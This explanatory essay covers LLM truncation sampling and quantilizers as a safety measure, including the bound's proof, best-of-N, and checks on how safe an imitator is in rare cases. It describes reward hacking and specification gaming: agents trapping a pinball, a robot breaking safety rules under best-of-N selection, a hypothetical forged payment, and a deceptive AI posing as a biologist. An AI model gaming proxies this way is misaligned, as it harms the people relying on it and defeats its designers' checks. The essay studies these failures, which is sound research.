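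Next, they controlled for tuning effort, because a rule that gets more attempts will tend to have a higher best score by luck alone. They ran GSM8K on nine models, pretrained and tuned, with 31 temperatures and six cutoff settings for each truncation rule, which took about 6,000 hours on A100 chips. They then drew equal numbers of settings for each rule, from 1 to 100, and compared the best scores. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts had the wrong format for most of the models. With the format corrected, min-p did better than the other rules on two of 12 models.

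The creative-writing test, in which GPT-4 Turbo judged stories against a fixed baseline, had the same weakness. Min-p had received about twice as much tuning as nucleus sampling and ten times as much as plain sampling. The original paper had also reported the higher of two win rates for min-p and the lower of two for nucleus sampling. In the fuller results Nguyen and colleagues later published, min-p's best setting won 56.5% of its comparisons, but the same setting with a different random seed won 52.9%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.7 points.

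The paper had also claimed that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p. The search behind this number produced many false matches, and Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the claim. They instead cited the popularity of software packages that offer min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this misleading too, since most users of those packages may never turn min-p on.

### The reply, and what the dispute leaves standing

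Nguyen and colleagues answered mainly by revising their paper. They added the missing scores and defended comparing rules at fixed temperatures, arguing that users often choose a temperature first. They also ran a new human study that used full-length stories and told participants to penalize incoherence. The new quality scores are below, with two for plain sampling because participants rated it twice.

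| Temperature | Plain sampling | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Nucleus, p = 0.95 | Min-p, b = 0.1 | Min-p, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 / 7.20 | 6.67 | 7.20 | 7.57 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 1.03 / 1.30 | 7.37 | 1.37 | 7.50 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 1.03 / 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.03 | 5.80 | 1.27 |

Nguyen and colleagues point to the bottom row, where only min-p with b = 0.1 produces readable stories. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that those stories are worse than stories sampled at temperature 1. The best scores are 7.57 for min-p, 7.43 for plain sampling and 7.37 for nucleus sampling, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3. Diversity scores follow the same pattern after correcting a min-p score of 7.80 that should apparently be 5.80.

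The reply leaves it unclear why plain sampling scored about 6.8 for quality at temperature 3 in the original study but 1 in the new one. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to the earlier software, which they say applied temperature after truncation. But plain sampling has no truncation, so the order can't affect it. The stricter instructions may explain part of the drop. The earlier software may also have truncated by default, in which case the stories labelled as plain samples were truncated too.

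Min-p tolerates a badly chosen temperature much better than nucleus sampling does, which is useful when a user picks the temperature. But nobody has shown that it gives better text or answers than a well-tuned alternative. One claim has been tested less thoroughly. Nguyen and colleagues found that min-p gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the variety of correct solutions on GSM8K, using 20 settings per rule on one model. The sweep by Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't test this claim because it recorded only accuracy.

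### Newer comparisons

Ding and colleagues, who proposed min-k, compared it with older rules on several models. These are the GSM8K scores for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 20 | 75.4 | 54.1 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 76.3 | 46.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 75.4 | 62.7 | 28.8 | 0 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
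| Min-k | 77.4 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.8 |

At temperature 1, all the scores are within two points of each other. The test has 1,319 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the ranking means little. At temperature 2 and above, the two rules whose cutoffs don't depend on temperature score much higher than the others. As the previous section explained, this follows almost directly from how those rules are defined.

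The model matters at least as much as the truncation rule. When a model puts nearly all of its probability on one token, there is little tail to cut. With nucleus sampling, Qwen3 4B scored 92.8% at temperature 1 and 91.7% at temperature 3. La Rosa's tests without truncation showed a similar spread between models.

Human raters compared 200 pairs of texts, preferring min-k in 75 and top-nσ in 67 and calling 58 a tie. The difference between the two rules isn't significant. The newer rules still work at very high temperatures, but these results give no reason to use one. In creative writing with Llama 3 8B, judged by a DeepSeek model, min-k's win rate against greedy decoding fell from 58.6% at temperature 1 to 52.8% at temperature 10.

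### Sampling settings in deployed models

Some developers have restricted or discouraged changes to sampling settings, especially for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. According to its documentation, OpenAI fixed temperature and top-p at 1 for o1-preview in 2024. Those values leave the model's distribution unchanged, though OpenAI may apply other rules internally. Its GPT-5 reasoning models of 2025 didn't accept either setting. Anthropic let users set temperature, top-p and top-k for its Claude 4 models of 2025, but with extended thinking turned on, users couldn't change temperature or top-k and could set top-p only between 0.95 and 1. In its guide to Gemini 3, from late 2025, Google advised leaving the temperature at 1 because lower values could make the model loop.

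Developers of open-weight models can only recommend settings, since users run the models themselves. The recommendations from 2025 mostly include mild truncation:

| Model | Temperature | Truncation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6 | top-p 0.95 |
| Qwen3, thinking mode | 0.6 | top-p 0.95, top-k 20, min-p off |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.0 | top-p 0.95 |
| gpt-oss | 1.0 | none |

Qwen's developers also warn against greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetition, so loops are still a problem in models far stronger than GPT-2. The recommendation for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, suggests that at least some recent models don't need truncation.

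Truncation can also fail because of software bugs. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described a fault in the top-k step it used when serving Claude on Google's TPU chips. To save time, the program found the most likely tokens by an approximate method, but a compiler bug made this method return completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic exposed this bug when it removed an earlier workaround for a related one, which sometimes dropped the most likely token. It then switched to an exact top-k operation. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

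### What gets cut

Truncation also removes some correct continuations. When a document starts with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 always picks "Trump", which rules out text about any other Donald. Hewitt and colleagues warn that truncation may stop models from discussing topics and names that are already rare. Strict truncation helps, however, when there is only one right answer. Given a prompt that lists countries and their capitals, nucleus sampling allowed only the correct city, while epsilon and eta sampling also allowed others.

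Truncation hurts when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Suppose a common misconception has a probability of 92% and the truth has 4%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and min-p with b = 0.1 both keep only the misconception. A hundred plain samples would include the truth with a probability of 98%, but truncated samples would never include it. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this problem for rare facts whose probability is no higher than that of noise.

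Truncation also harms unusual styles, though less visibly, because a single token outside the kept set makes a whole text impossible to produce. If each token of human prose had a 3% chance of falling outside that set, independently of the others, only about one 200-token passage in 440 could be produced. Most of the lost passages have close substitutes that replace, for example, one adjective with a more common one, but there is no close substitute for the work of a poet who depends on uncommon adjectives. MAUVE and similar measures would barely change, because they compare large collections of text and each lost name or mannerism is a tiny part of the whole.

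### Training on truncated text

The loss can become permanent when truncated output is used to train the next model. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) analysed this in *A Tale of Tails*, using a simple learner that gets an item right only if it has seen it before. As in Cao and colleagues' account of derailment, the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. With n real examples, the error shrinks roughly as n^(1/α − 1), so more data always helps. If a generator has cut every item beyond rank k, the error becomes roughly

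n^(1/α − 1) + k^(1 − α)

The second term doesn't depend on n. With α = 1.5 and k = 10,000, the missing items make up about 0.8% of real occurrences, and the learner will get those wrong however much synthetic text it trains on. Reducing this error to a tenth requires k to be 100 times larger. Any finite sample also misses some rare items, so the cut can occur without a truncation rule. In experiments with Llama 2 and with small models trained on arithmetic, the error leveled off in a similar way.

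Mixing in real data helps, because the real part still contains the tail. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that error keeps growing if each generation of models trains only on its predecessor's output, but stays bounded if synthetic data is added to the original real data. The bounded error can still be too high, though. Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that, in a regression setting, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. The worry for imitators is that web text increasingly includes the output of truncated samplers, and a model that learns from this text faithfully will give too little probability to the rare things people write.

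Truncation also affects reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own samples. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 (2025) describes top-p and top-k as useful at this stage because they keep the model from producing extremely unlikely tokens that training would then treat as targets. But they also introduce an error when training compares a token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the older version that sampled it. If the older version chose from 20 tokens and the updated model's probability is computed over the whole vocabulary, the two probabilities aren't comparable, and training can become unstable. To fix this, DeepSeek records which tokens survived truncation at each step and applies the same mask to the updated model. According to the report, combining top-p with these masks kept the model's language consistent during training.

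## What does the quantilizer's guarantee demand of its base distribution?

The quantilizer's guarantee is useful only if the probability of catastrophe under the base distribution is far smaller than q, the fraction of that distribution from which the agent picks. The guarantee also fails if ordinary actions have large benefits that the utility function leaves out, and it weakens very quickly when the agent quantilizes a long series of decisions one at a time. Finding a base distribution that meets these conditions is much harder than proving the theorem, which takes only a few lines.

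### The definition and the bound

Each action a has a base probability γ(a) and an expected utility U(a). A q-quantilizer sorts the actions from best to worst by U and goes down the list until their base probabilities add up to at least q. Each action above this cutoff gets probability γ(a)/q, the action at the cutoff gets the remaining probability, and every action below it gets zero. With q = 1, the agent is a plain imitator. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that chooses only among actions with nonzero base probability.

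In the earlier example of the bookkeeper with the 400-euro invoice, suppose the utility function is the money left in the account at the end of the month. Suppose also that 4% of bookkeepers would ask the supplier for a discount, one in a million would send a forged payment confirmation, and the rest would pay in full. Forgery ranks first because it saves the whole 400 euros.

| | Forge a confirmation | Ask for a discount | Pay in full |
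|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.0001% | 4% | 96% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.001% | 40% | 60% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0 |
| Best of 100 samples | 0.01% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With q = 0.01, a base rate of one in a million becomes one in ten thousand, the most the quantilizer bound allows. If q were one in a million, the quantilizer would forge a confirmation every time.

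To prove the bound, write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. For every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Above the cutoff the two sides are equal, and below it Q(a) is zero. The action at the cutoff gets 1 minus the total that the better actions received. Together with those better actions it has a base probability of at least q, so its share can't exceed γ(a)/q either. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

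Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost under the base distribution. If c is 1 for catastrophic actions and 0 for all others, both sums are probabilities of catastrophe.

The proof doesn't depend on the utility function, so the bound holds however badly the designers chose it. They don't need to know the cost function either. But the bound describes the worst case, which occurs only if all the harmful actions rank in the top fraction q. It can also be uninformative. If the base distribution leads to catastrophe once in 50 decisions and q is 0.01, the bound on the probability of catastrophe is 2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

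### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any strategy whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for every non-negative cost function.

If a strategy takes some action a* with probability above γ(a*)/q, it breaks the constraint for the cost function that equals 1/γ(a*) at a* and zero elsewhere, because the expected cost is 1 under the base distribution and more than 1/q under the strategy. Every permitted strategy must therefore give each action a a probability of at most γ(a)/q. To get the most utility under this cap, a strategy gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is how a quantilizer is defined.

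If the base distribution never produces an action, the cap on that action's probability is zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that a strategy that gives such an action any probability can lose without limit. This rules out some natural ways of mixing imitation with optimization, such as choosing the single action with the highest weighted sum of utility and similarity to human behaviour. If actions vary continuously, any single action has a base probability of zero, so there is no limit on the harm it might do.

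The converse assumes that the designers know nothing about the harm except its average under the base distribution. Designers who know more, for example that the utility function is roughly right or that a person will review the plan before anyone acts on it, may be able to do better than a quantilizer.

### Drawing N samples and keeping the best

A language model has too many possible actions to list and sort, so in practice a program would draw N samples from the base distribution and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. This method can only output an action it has sampled, and the chance of sampling a particular action at least once in N draws is at most N times that action's base probability. So best-of-N satisfies the quantilizer bound with N in place of 1/q.

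Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability, assuming that no two outputs have the same score. If F is the base probability of drawing an output that scores no higher than y, and F⁻ is the base probability of drawing one that scores strictly lower, then best-of-N outputs y with probability

F^N − (F⁻)^N

The difference F − F⁻ is the base probability of y. The slope of x^N is at most N for x between 0 and 1, so the formula gives the same cap.

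Best-of-N uses this cap slightly less efficiently than a true quantilizer. All 100 samples fall outside the top 1% of the base distribution about 37% of the time, so best-of-100 sometimes pays the invoice in full, while the 0.01-quantilizer never does. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-N outscores a fresh sample from the base distribution at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 99.0% for N = 100. The 0.01-quantilizer does so 99.5% of the time. A program can get closer to the true quantilizer by estimating the score cutoff for the top 1% and drawing samples until one passes it.

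People who tune language models usually track the KL divergence of the new distribution from the base distribution, which only averages the logarithm of the density ratio. For best-of-N it is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 nats for N = 100. Several earlier papers had treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper limit. Limiting this average doesn't limit the largest ratio to the same degree. A strategy that forged a confirmation 30% of the time and otherwise copied the base distribution would also stay within 3.6 nats, even though it would multiply the rate of forgery by 300,000. So the KL penalties common in reinforcement learning don't by themselves provide the quantilizer bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of divergences for best-of-N. The divergence at one end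 of the family is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, and its bound is ln N, which agrees with the cap.

Besides being safe, the base distribution must cover good responses. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), this coverage and the error in the scores limit the reward that Best-of-N or any similar method can achieve, however much computation it uses.

### Hidden benefits as well as hidden harms

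The proof assumes that costs are never negative, which excludes actions whose real value is higher than their utility score. For example, a bookkeeper might spend ten minutes phoning a supplier to check changed bank details. A utility function that rewards speed counts only the lost time, so the call ranks low and a quantilizer would drop it.

Carey considers a utility function that misses good things as well as bad ones. The agent's true performance is the sum of the utility U, which it can see, and a hidden reward. The designers know only that the hidden reward averages at least −k when people act. The best guaranteed performance then depends on how high or low the hidden reward can be for a single action.

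| Hidden reward of a single action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no lower limit | Quantilizer | its average U, plus c, minus (k + c)/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Maximizer or imitator | the larger of (highest U − c) and (average human U − k) |
| No limit either way | Imitator | average human U − k |

Taylor's original setting is the top row with c = 0, where the utility function overlooks harms but no benefits. If people's hidden harm averages 1 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's hidden harm averages at most 10. If single actions can also have hidden benefits of up to 5, the limit rises to 55. It rises because people's average may now be low only because large benefits cancel out large harms, and the quantilizer may keep the harms while dropping the benefits.

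In the middle row, a quantilizer never takes some of the actions that people take. If all the hidden benefit is in those actions, every other action could have the worst possible hidden reward, −c, without lowering the human average. The quantilizer would then lose as much as a maximizer and get less utility. In the bottom row, any strategy other than imitation takes some action more often than people do and another less often. If the first is hugely harmful and the second hugely beneficial, people still do fine on average, but the strategy's losses have no limit.

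Which row is realistic depends on the task. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. That could be true of open-ended work in the real world, where small decisions can have large, distant effects, good or bad. The top row is a more plausible approximation for a narrow task with a well-chosen utility function. Designers might also notice that a quantilizer has stopped making useful phone calls and correct the utility function, but they can do this only for benefits they know about.

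Even in the top row, quantilizing doesn't always improve guaranteed performance. With c = 0, going from q = 1 to q = 0.1 raises the possible hidden loss from k to 10k, so the agent has to gain more than 9k in utility to make up for it. It can do so only if some fairly common human actions are much better than the average one.

### One decision or many

The bound applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes T choices in a row, each can multiply probabilities by 1/q, so a particular series of choices can become 1/q^T times as likely as under the base distribution.

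Taylor illustrates this with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and the base distribution is uniform. An agent that quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8 always names two numbers above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair with probability 1/64, so if those pairs are the only harmful ones, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the base cost. If the agent instead treats the pair as a single action and ranks pairs by their sum, it picks at random from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. These make up an eighth of all pairs, and only an eighth of them have both numbers above 0.875, so the expected cost is 8 times the base cost, which is within the bound.

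With q = 0.1 and ten decisions, the factor is ten billion. To keep the total factor at 10, the agent would have to pick from the best 79% at each decision, ruling out only the worst 21%.

The problem goes away if the total harm over independent decisions is the sum of the harms of each, because the factor for the sum is then still 1/q. Taylor uses a stock-trading program to show why it is dangerous to assume this. Every minute the program buys or sells one share of Google, and under the base distribution each is equally likely. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as software. A trader whose trades spelled out the code of a hostile AI would cause a disaster. Yet each trade has a base probability of one half, so anyone who assumed that harms add up would calculate that the trader is at most twice as harmful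 as random trading. The base probability of the whole sequence is 2 to the power −1,000,000. The example shows only that a rule which checks one decision at a time can't exclude that sequence, and Taylor doesn't suggest that quantilizing each decision separately would ever produce it.

The remedy is to treat the whole plan as a single action. A quantilizer with q equal to one in a million would then choose roughly the best of a million complete human plans, and could cause a given disaster at most a million times as often as a person would. For an agent that reacts to events, the "action" has to be a complete policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The designers then need to know that a harmful plan is rare as a whole in the base distribution, which they can't establish by checking how common each step is.

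### How quantilizers did in practice

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the reward the agent sees (the proxy) differs from what the designer wants, and compared them with an imitator and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

| Task | Real aim | Proxy | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive out of a valley quickly | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
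| Hopper | Move forward without falling | Forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, about the same at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Score points without trapping the ball | Points | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximizer on all three tasks but clearly beat the imitator only on Hopper, so the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too strong. The results also don't follow the theory. The guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because it is the only task whose hidden reward has an upper limit (the penalty for trapping the ball can't be positive). Quantilization probably worked well on Hopper because leaning forward was correlated with good performance among the human players.

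These agents were only approximate quantilizers. Carey trained each one to copy the best fraction q of the recorded human attempts, so it never had access to the base distribution, and nothing capped the probabilities that the trained network gave to other actions. The top 1% was also a small sample, about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper attempts, 9 of the 901 Mountain Car attempts and 4 of the 380 pinball games. With so few examples, a network trained on a better set of attempts could easily still play worse.

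### Where would the base distribution come from?

In an online discussion of Taylor's suggestion to use human actions as the base, a questioner saw a dilemma. If machine learning predicts people very well, it should assign nearly all the probability to one action in each situation. The top 1% of a distribution with only one action is that same action, so a quantilizer would add nothing to imitation. If the predictions are poor, the distribution's spread reflects the algorithm's quirks instead of the range of sensible human actions. The person could deliberately act at random to help the quantilizer, but it isn't clear how anyone would do this well.

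The reply was that people often fail to choose a plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad. A designer could therefore collect the predicted choices under slightly different circumstances, such as listing the options in a different order, making the room a little colder, or supposing that the person had just thought of some random words. Such changes can make decisions worse (a colder room can distort the choice of whether to take a jacket), but the replier expected them to be usually harmless.

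The dilemma is most severe when an imitator models one known person in a fully described situation. A language model's input usually doesn't fully specify the author or their circumstances, so even a perfect model would spread its probability over many possible authors. This gives a quantilizer the variety it needs, but those authors include careless and malicious ones. The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer, because real imitators have errors in their tails and those errors come from the algorithm.

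Prompts can narrow the range of authors a model imitates, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking for the plan of someone both good and extremely capable. But conditioning on an event of probability p can make any output up to 1/p times more likely, exactly as a quantilizer with q = p can. Carey made this point about GPT-3 in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), describing such a model as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt. That probability is very low for most prompts, so any guarantee relative to human writing as a whole is very weak. A designer can avoid this weakness only by trusting the distribution of continuations after the prompt, which is a stronger assumption than trusting human text in general.

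The base distribution doesn't have to come from people. Another participant in the same discussion suggested weighting actions by how little they affect the world, which would avoid needing a complicated model of humans. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an agent a uniform distribution over the states it can reach. Some of these states have a faulty reward signal, as when standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's sensor and produces the maximum reward. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold and stays there.

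Suppose at most 0.1% of the states are faulty and at least 3.2% of the states have rewards above 0.968 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The agent chooses among the states above this threshold, at most about one in 32 of which is faulty, and its average reward falls short of the best possible by no more than about 0.06. Under similar conditions, agents that maximize can fall short by nearly 1.

This result depends heavily on what the agent samples from. Everitt and colleagues warn that choosing at random among high-reward policies, instead of high-reward states, may not help at all. Thousands of different policies may lead to the shower, so most of the candidates could lead to the same fault. A distribution that is uniform over states can be far from uniform over policies, and the fault may be rare under only one of the two uniform distributions. A uniform distribution's lack of human bias is therefore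 not evidence that it is safe.

### Is a stronger quantilizer always less safe?

Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizing an imitator gains little, because what makes the agent more powerful also makes it more dangerous. An agent that takes one sample is about as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution. With more samples, the model may imitate a brilliant biologist having the best insight of their life, but it may also imitate someone too capable to exist today, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The gain also takes a lot of computation, since a quantilizer with q equal to one in a million needs about a million samples to achieve about 20 bits of selection. Jermyn thinks that training a larger model for longer would probably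 be a better use of that computation.

One commenter replied that Jermyn had made the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that search for the best action without imitating anyone, not to make imitators safer. They are intended for cases where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require very strict selection. The commenter thought the trade-off between power and safety mattered less than the chance that the training distribution was unsafe, and suggested reducing the computation needed by training a second model on the selected outputs.

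Another commenter described a related way to gain power gradually, in which the model keeps training on its own outputs while the standard for a good result slowly rises. Jermyn still worried that there could be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model. The arithmetic supports this worry, because the caps multiply if each round of training copies a 0.1-quantilizer of the previous round's model. After six rounds, an action can be a million times more likely than it was under the original base distribution.

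Another objection in the discussion was that the guarantee fails if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Strictly, the theorem needs only a finite average cost under the base distribution. But without a limit on the cost of single actions, sampling can't establish that average, because one unseen action could outweigh all the others.

Jermyn's trade-off holds for the guarantee, since 1/q grows as q shrinks. The actual risk can rise or fall as q shrinks, depending on whether the harmful actions get high or low scores. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured this with a simulated robot. They sampled up to 75 short movements from a model that learned from demonstrations, scored each for progress and safety in a simulator, and had the robot carry out the highest-scoring one.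 Across 60 task settings, the robot broke a safety rule in 10.3% of its attempts without selection. With the best of 75 and accurate scores, the rate fell to 4.5%. When the scoring simulator had deliberate errors, the rate was 9.1%, so selection still helped slightly on average.

In some tasks, selection did harm. With one type of error, violations in a banana-placing task rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50. Each rate comes from only ten attempts, and Khattar and colleagues picked out this task because it showed the effect strongly. In a separate test, they allowed only movements that the faulty simulator rated as safe, but the number of decisions that broke a rule still rose from 95 to 161 as N went from 5 to 75. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar reversal for text, where the true quality of the best-of-N response eventually fell as N grew.

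The quantilizer bound would not have helped this robot. It already broke the rules in a tenth of attempts when sampling from its base distribution, and each attempt involved up to 40 selections, so the worst-case factor for a whole attempt was 75⁴⁰, or about 10⁷⁵. The measured changes were tiny by comparison because the scores, though faulty, were still related to safety. A quantilizer's designers can hope that their scores will be too, but the guarantee is for the case in which the scores favour precisely the most harmful actions, and the only protection then is that those actions are rare in the base distribution.

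## Can anyone verify that a learned distribution is safe enough in its tail?

Nobody can yet verify that a realistic imitator is safe enough in its tail when the target is something like one catastrophe in 100 million decisions. A low log-loss is far from enough to establish this. Plain sampling would require hundreds of millions of trials and a reliable way to recognize a catastrophe. Newer methods estimate the probability of rare events from fewer samples, but researchers have checked them only on much more common events or on very small models.

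### The bound depends on the model's rate

The quantilizer bound holds for any base distribution, including an imitator. If the imitator takes a catastrophic action E with probability m(E), a quantilizer built on it does so with probability at most m(E)/q. This bound does not include the human rate h(E), so to get a guarantee relative to people, designers would also need a limit on the density ratio m(E)/h(E), which is infinite if people never do E and the model sometimes does.

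Training an imitator keeps KL(human‖learned) small, but this does not bound an agent's divergence from the trusted humans. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this divergence can be infinite even when the agent is close to the learned distribution.

A small KL divergence does not guarantee a safe tail. Suppose a model copies people perfectly 99% of the time and takes a catastrophic action, which people never take, the other 1%. KL(human‖learned) is then about 0.01 nats. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer bound on the probability of catastrophe is 0.01/0.01 = 1, which rules out nothing. If the utility function ranks the catastrophe first, it fills the whole top 1% of the base distribution, and the quantilizer selects it every time. Best-of-100 would select it 63% of the time.

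The 0.01 nats is the total for one decision. For a 500-token plan, that is 0.00002 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 10.0002.

### What a low log-loss guarantees

The example is close to the worst that can happen at that KL. To see why, we need the Hellinger distance D between the two distributions, defined by

D² = Σ [√h(x) − √m(x)]²

For any kind of conduct E,

√m(E) ≤ √h(E) + D, and D² ≤ KL(human‖learned)

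The first inequality follows from the triangle inequality. The square roots of the probabilities of the outputs in E form two vectors, one for people and one for the model. Their lengths are √h(E) and √m(E), and the distance between them is at most D, so their lengths differ by at most D. The second inequality follows from −ln t ≥ 1 − t. Setting t = √(m(x)/h(x)), multiplying by 2h(x) and summing over all outputs gives the KL on the left and D² on the right.

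With a KL of 0.01 nats, the model's rate of E can be as high as about 1%, whether people never do E or do it once in a billion decisions. However rare E is among people, this KL alone can't be used to prove a limit much below 1%. A quantilizer's designers would like the model's rate to be at most a modest multiple of the human rate, but a small KL only guarantees that the model's rate is at most a small amount above the human rate. If the human rate is one in a billion, an increase of 1 percentage point makes E about ten million times as likely.

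If people do E once in a billion decisions, guaranteeing that the model does it at most once in 100 million requires a KL below about five billionths of a nat per decision. Nobody could confirm that from log-loss, because log-loss also includes the entropy of human behaviour, which is unknown. Even if that entropy were known exactly, and log-loss varied between human plans with a standard deviation of only one nat, estimating the average log-loss to within five billionths of a nat would take about 40 quadrillion plans.

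A model with a KL of 0.01 nats doesn't necessarily have a 1% catastrophe rate. All its excess probability may be on harmless errors such as misspelled invoices, and LeBrun and colleagues' small models did overestimate the probability of garbled text. But a model that puts its excess probability on typos can have exactly the same log-loss as one that puts it on emptying bank accounts.

### How many demonstrations would be enough?

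More data makes D smaller, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a formula for how fast. Their learner has a finite list of K candidate policies and picks the one with the lowest log-loss on n complete demonstrations. If the demonstrator's own policy is on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(K/δ) / n

They limit D rather than the KL because a single missing output can make the KL infinite, while D² never exceeds 2.

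The distance compares whole sequences of actions, and its formula doesn't include the length of a sequence. This partly addresses Ross and Bagnell's result that an imitator's losses can grow with the square of the number of steps. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that the losses of an imitator trained by log-loss grow only in proportion to the number of steps, provided the size of the candidate list doesn't grow with the number of steps. The list needn't grow if the imitator uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. The proof uses the fact that the imitator and the demonstrator follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the sequence is the same along either one's path.

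Together, the formula and the Hellinger inequality give the number of demonstrations needed to bound the rate of a rare event E. If people never do E, the model's rate is at most 2 ln(K/δ)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. With K = 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is about 20/n, so guaranteeing a rate of at most one in 100 million takes about two billion complete demonstrations.

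A real network has far more than 1,000 candidates. One with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power 16 billion possible settings, so by the formula it would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ demonstrations. That estimate is surely too high, because networks generalize much better than the number of possible settings suggests.

Some of this need for data is unavoidable, though. If one bookkeeper never empties the account and another does so once in 100 million decisions, records of the first bookkeeper's work can't rule out the second until they cover hundreds of millions of decisions. Foster and colleagues also prove that for some tasks with only two candidate policies, no imitation method's error can shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, even if the learner can consult the demonstrator during training. A designer can do better only by assuming something about people, for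 example that anyone who has paid a million invoices correctly won't empty the account on the next one.

A quantilizer needs a demonstrator whose choices vary, and for such demonstrators the gap in average reward generally shrinks only as 1/√n, rather than 1/n. But this slower term is proportional to how much the demonstrator's total reward varies. If reward depends only on whether a disaster happens, it hardly varies for people who almost never cause one, so 1/n remains roughly right for rare disasters.

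The assumption that the demonstrator's policy is on the list is harder to defend. No network is likely to be able to reproduce human behavior exactly. If none can, some error remains however much data the designers collect, and when the target is one in 100 million, even a tiny error can be too large. Foster and colleagues found that the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task in a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, but they measured average reward, which would hardly register a one-in-a-million fall.

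### Testing by sampling

A tester can draw plans from the imitator and check them for catastrophes, without needing the human distribution. This directly measures m(E), the rate that the bound uses.

If the true rate of catastrophe is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n, so n trials without a catastrophe give a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n. The table compares this with what the two earlier routes require when people never do E.

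| Rate to guarantee | KL must be below (nats per decision) | Demonstrations needed (1,000 candidates) | Trials without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 200,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 20 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00000001 | 2 billion | 300 million |

One in 100 million is a reasonable target. With q = 0.01, it limits the probability of catastrophe to one in a million per decision. In the worst case, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would then cause a catastrophe about once every three years.

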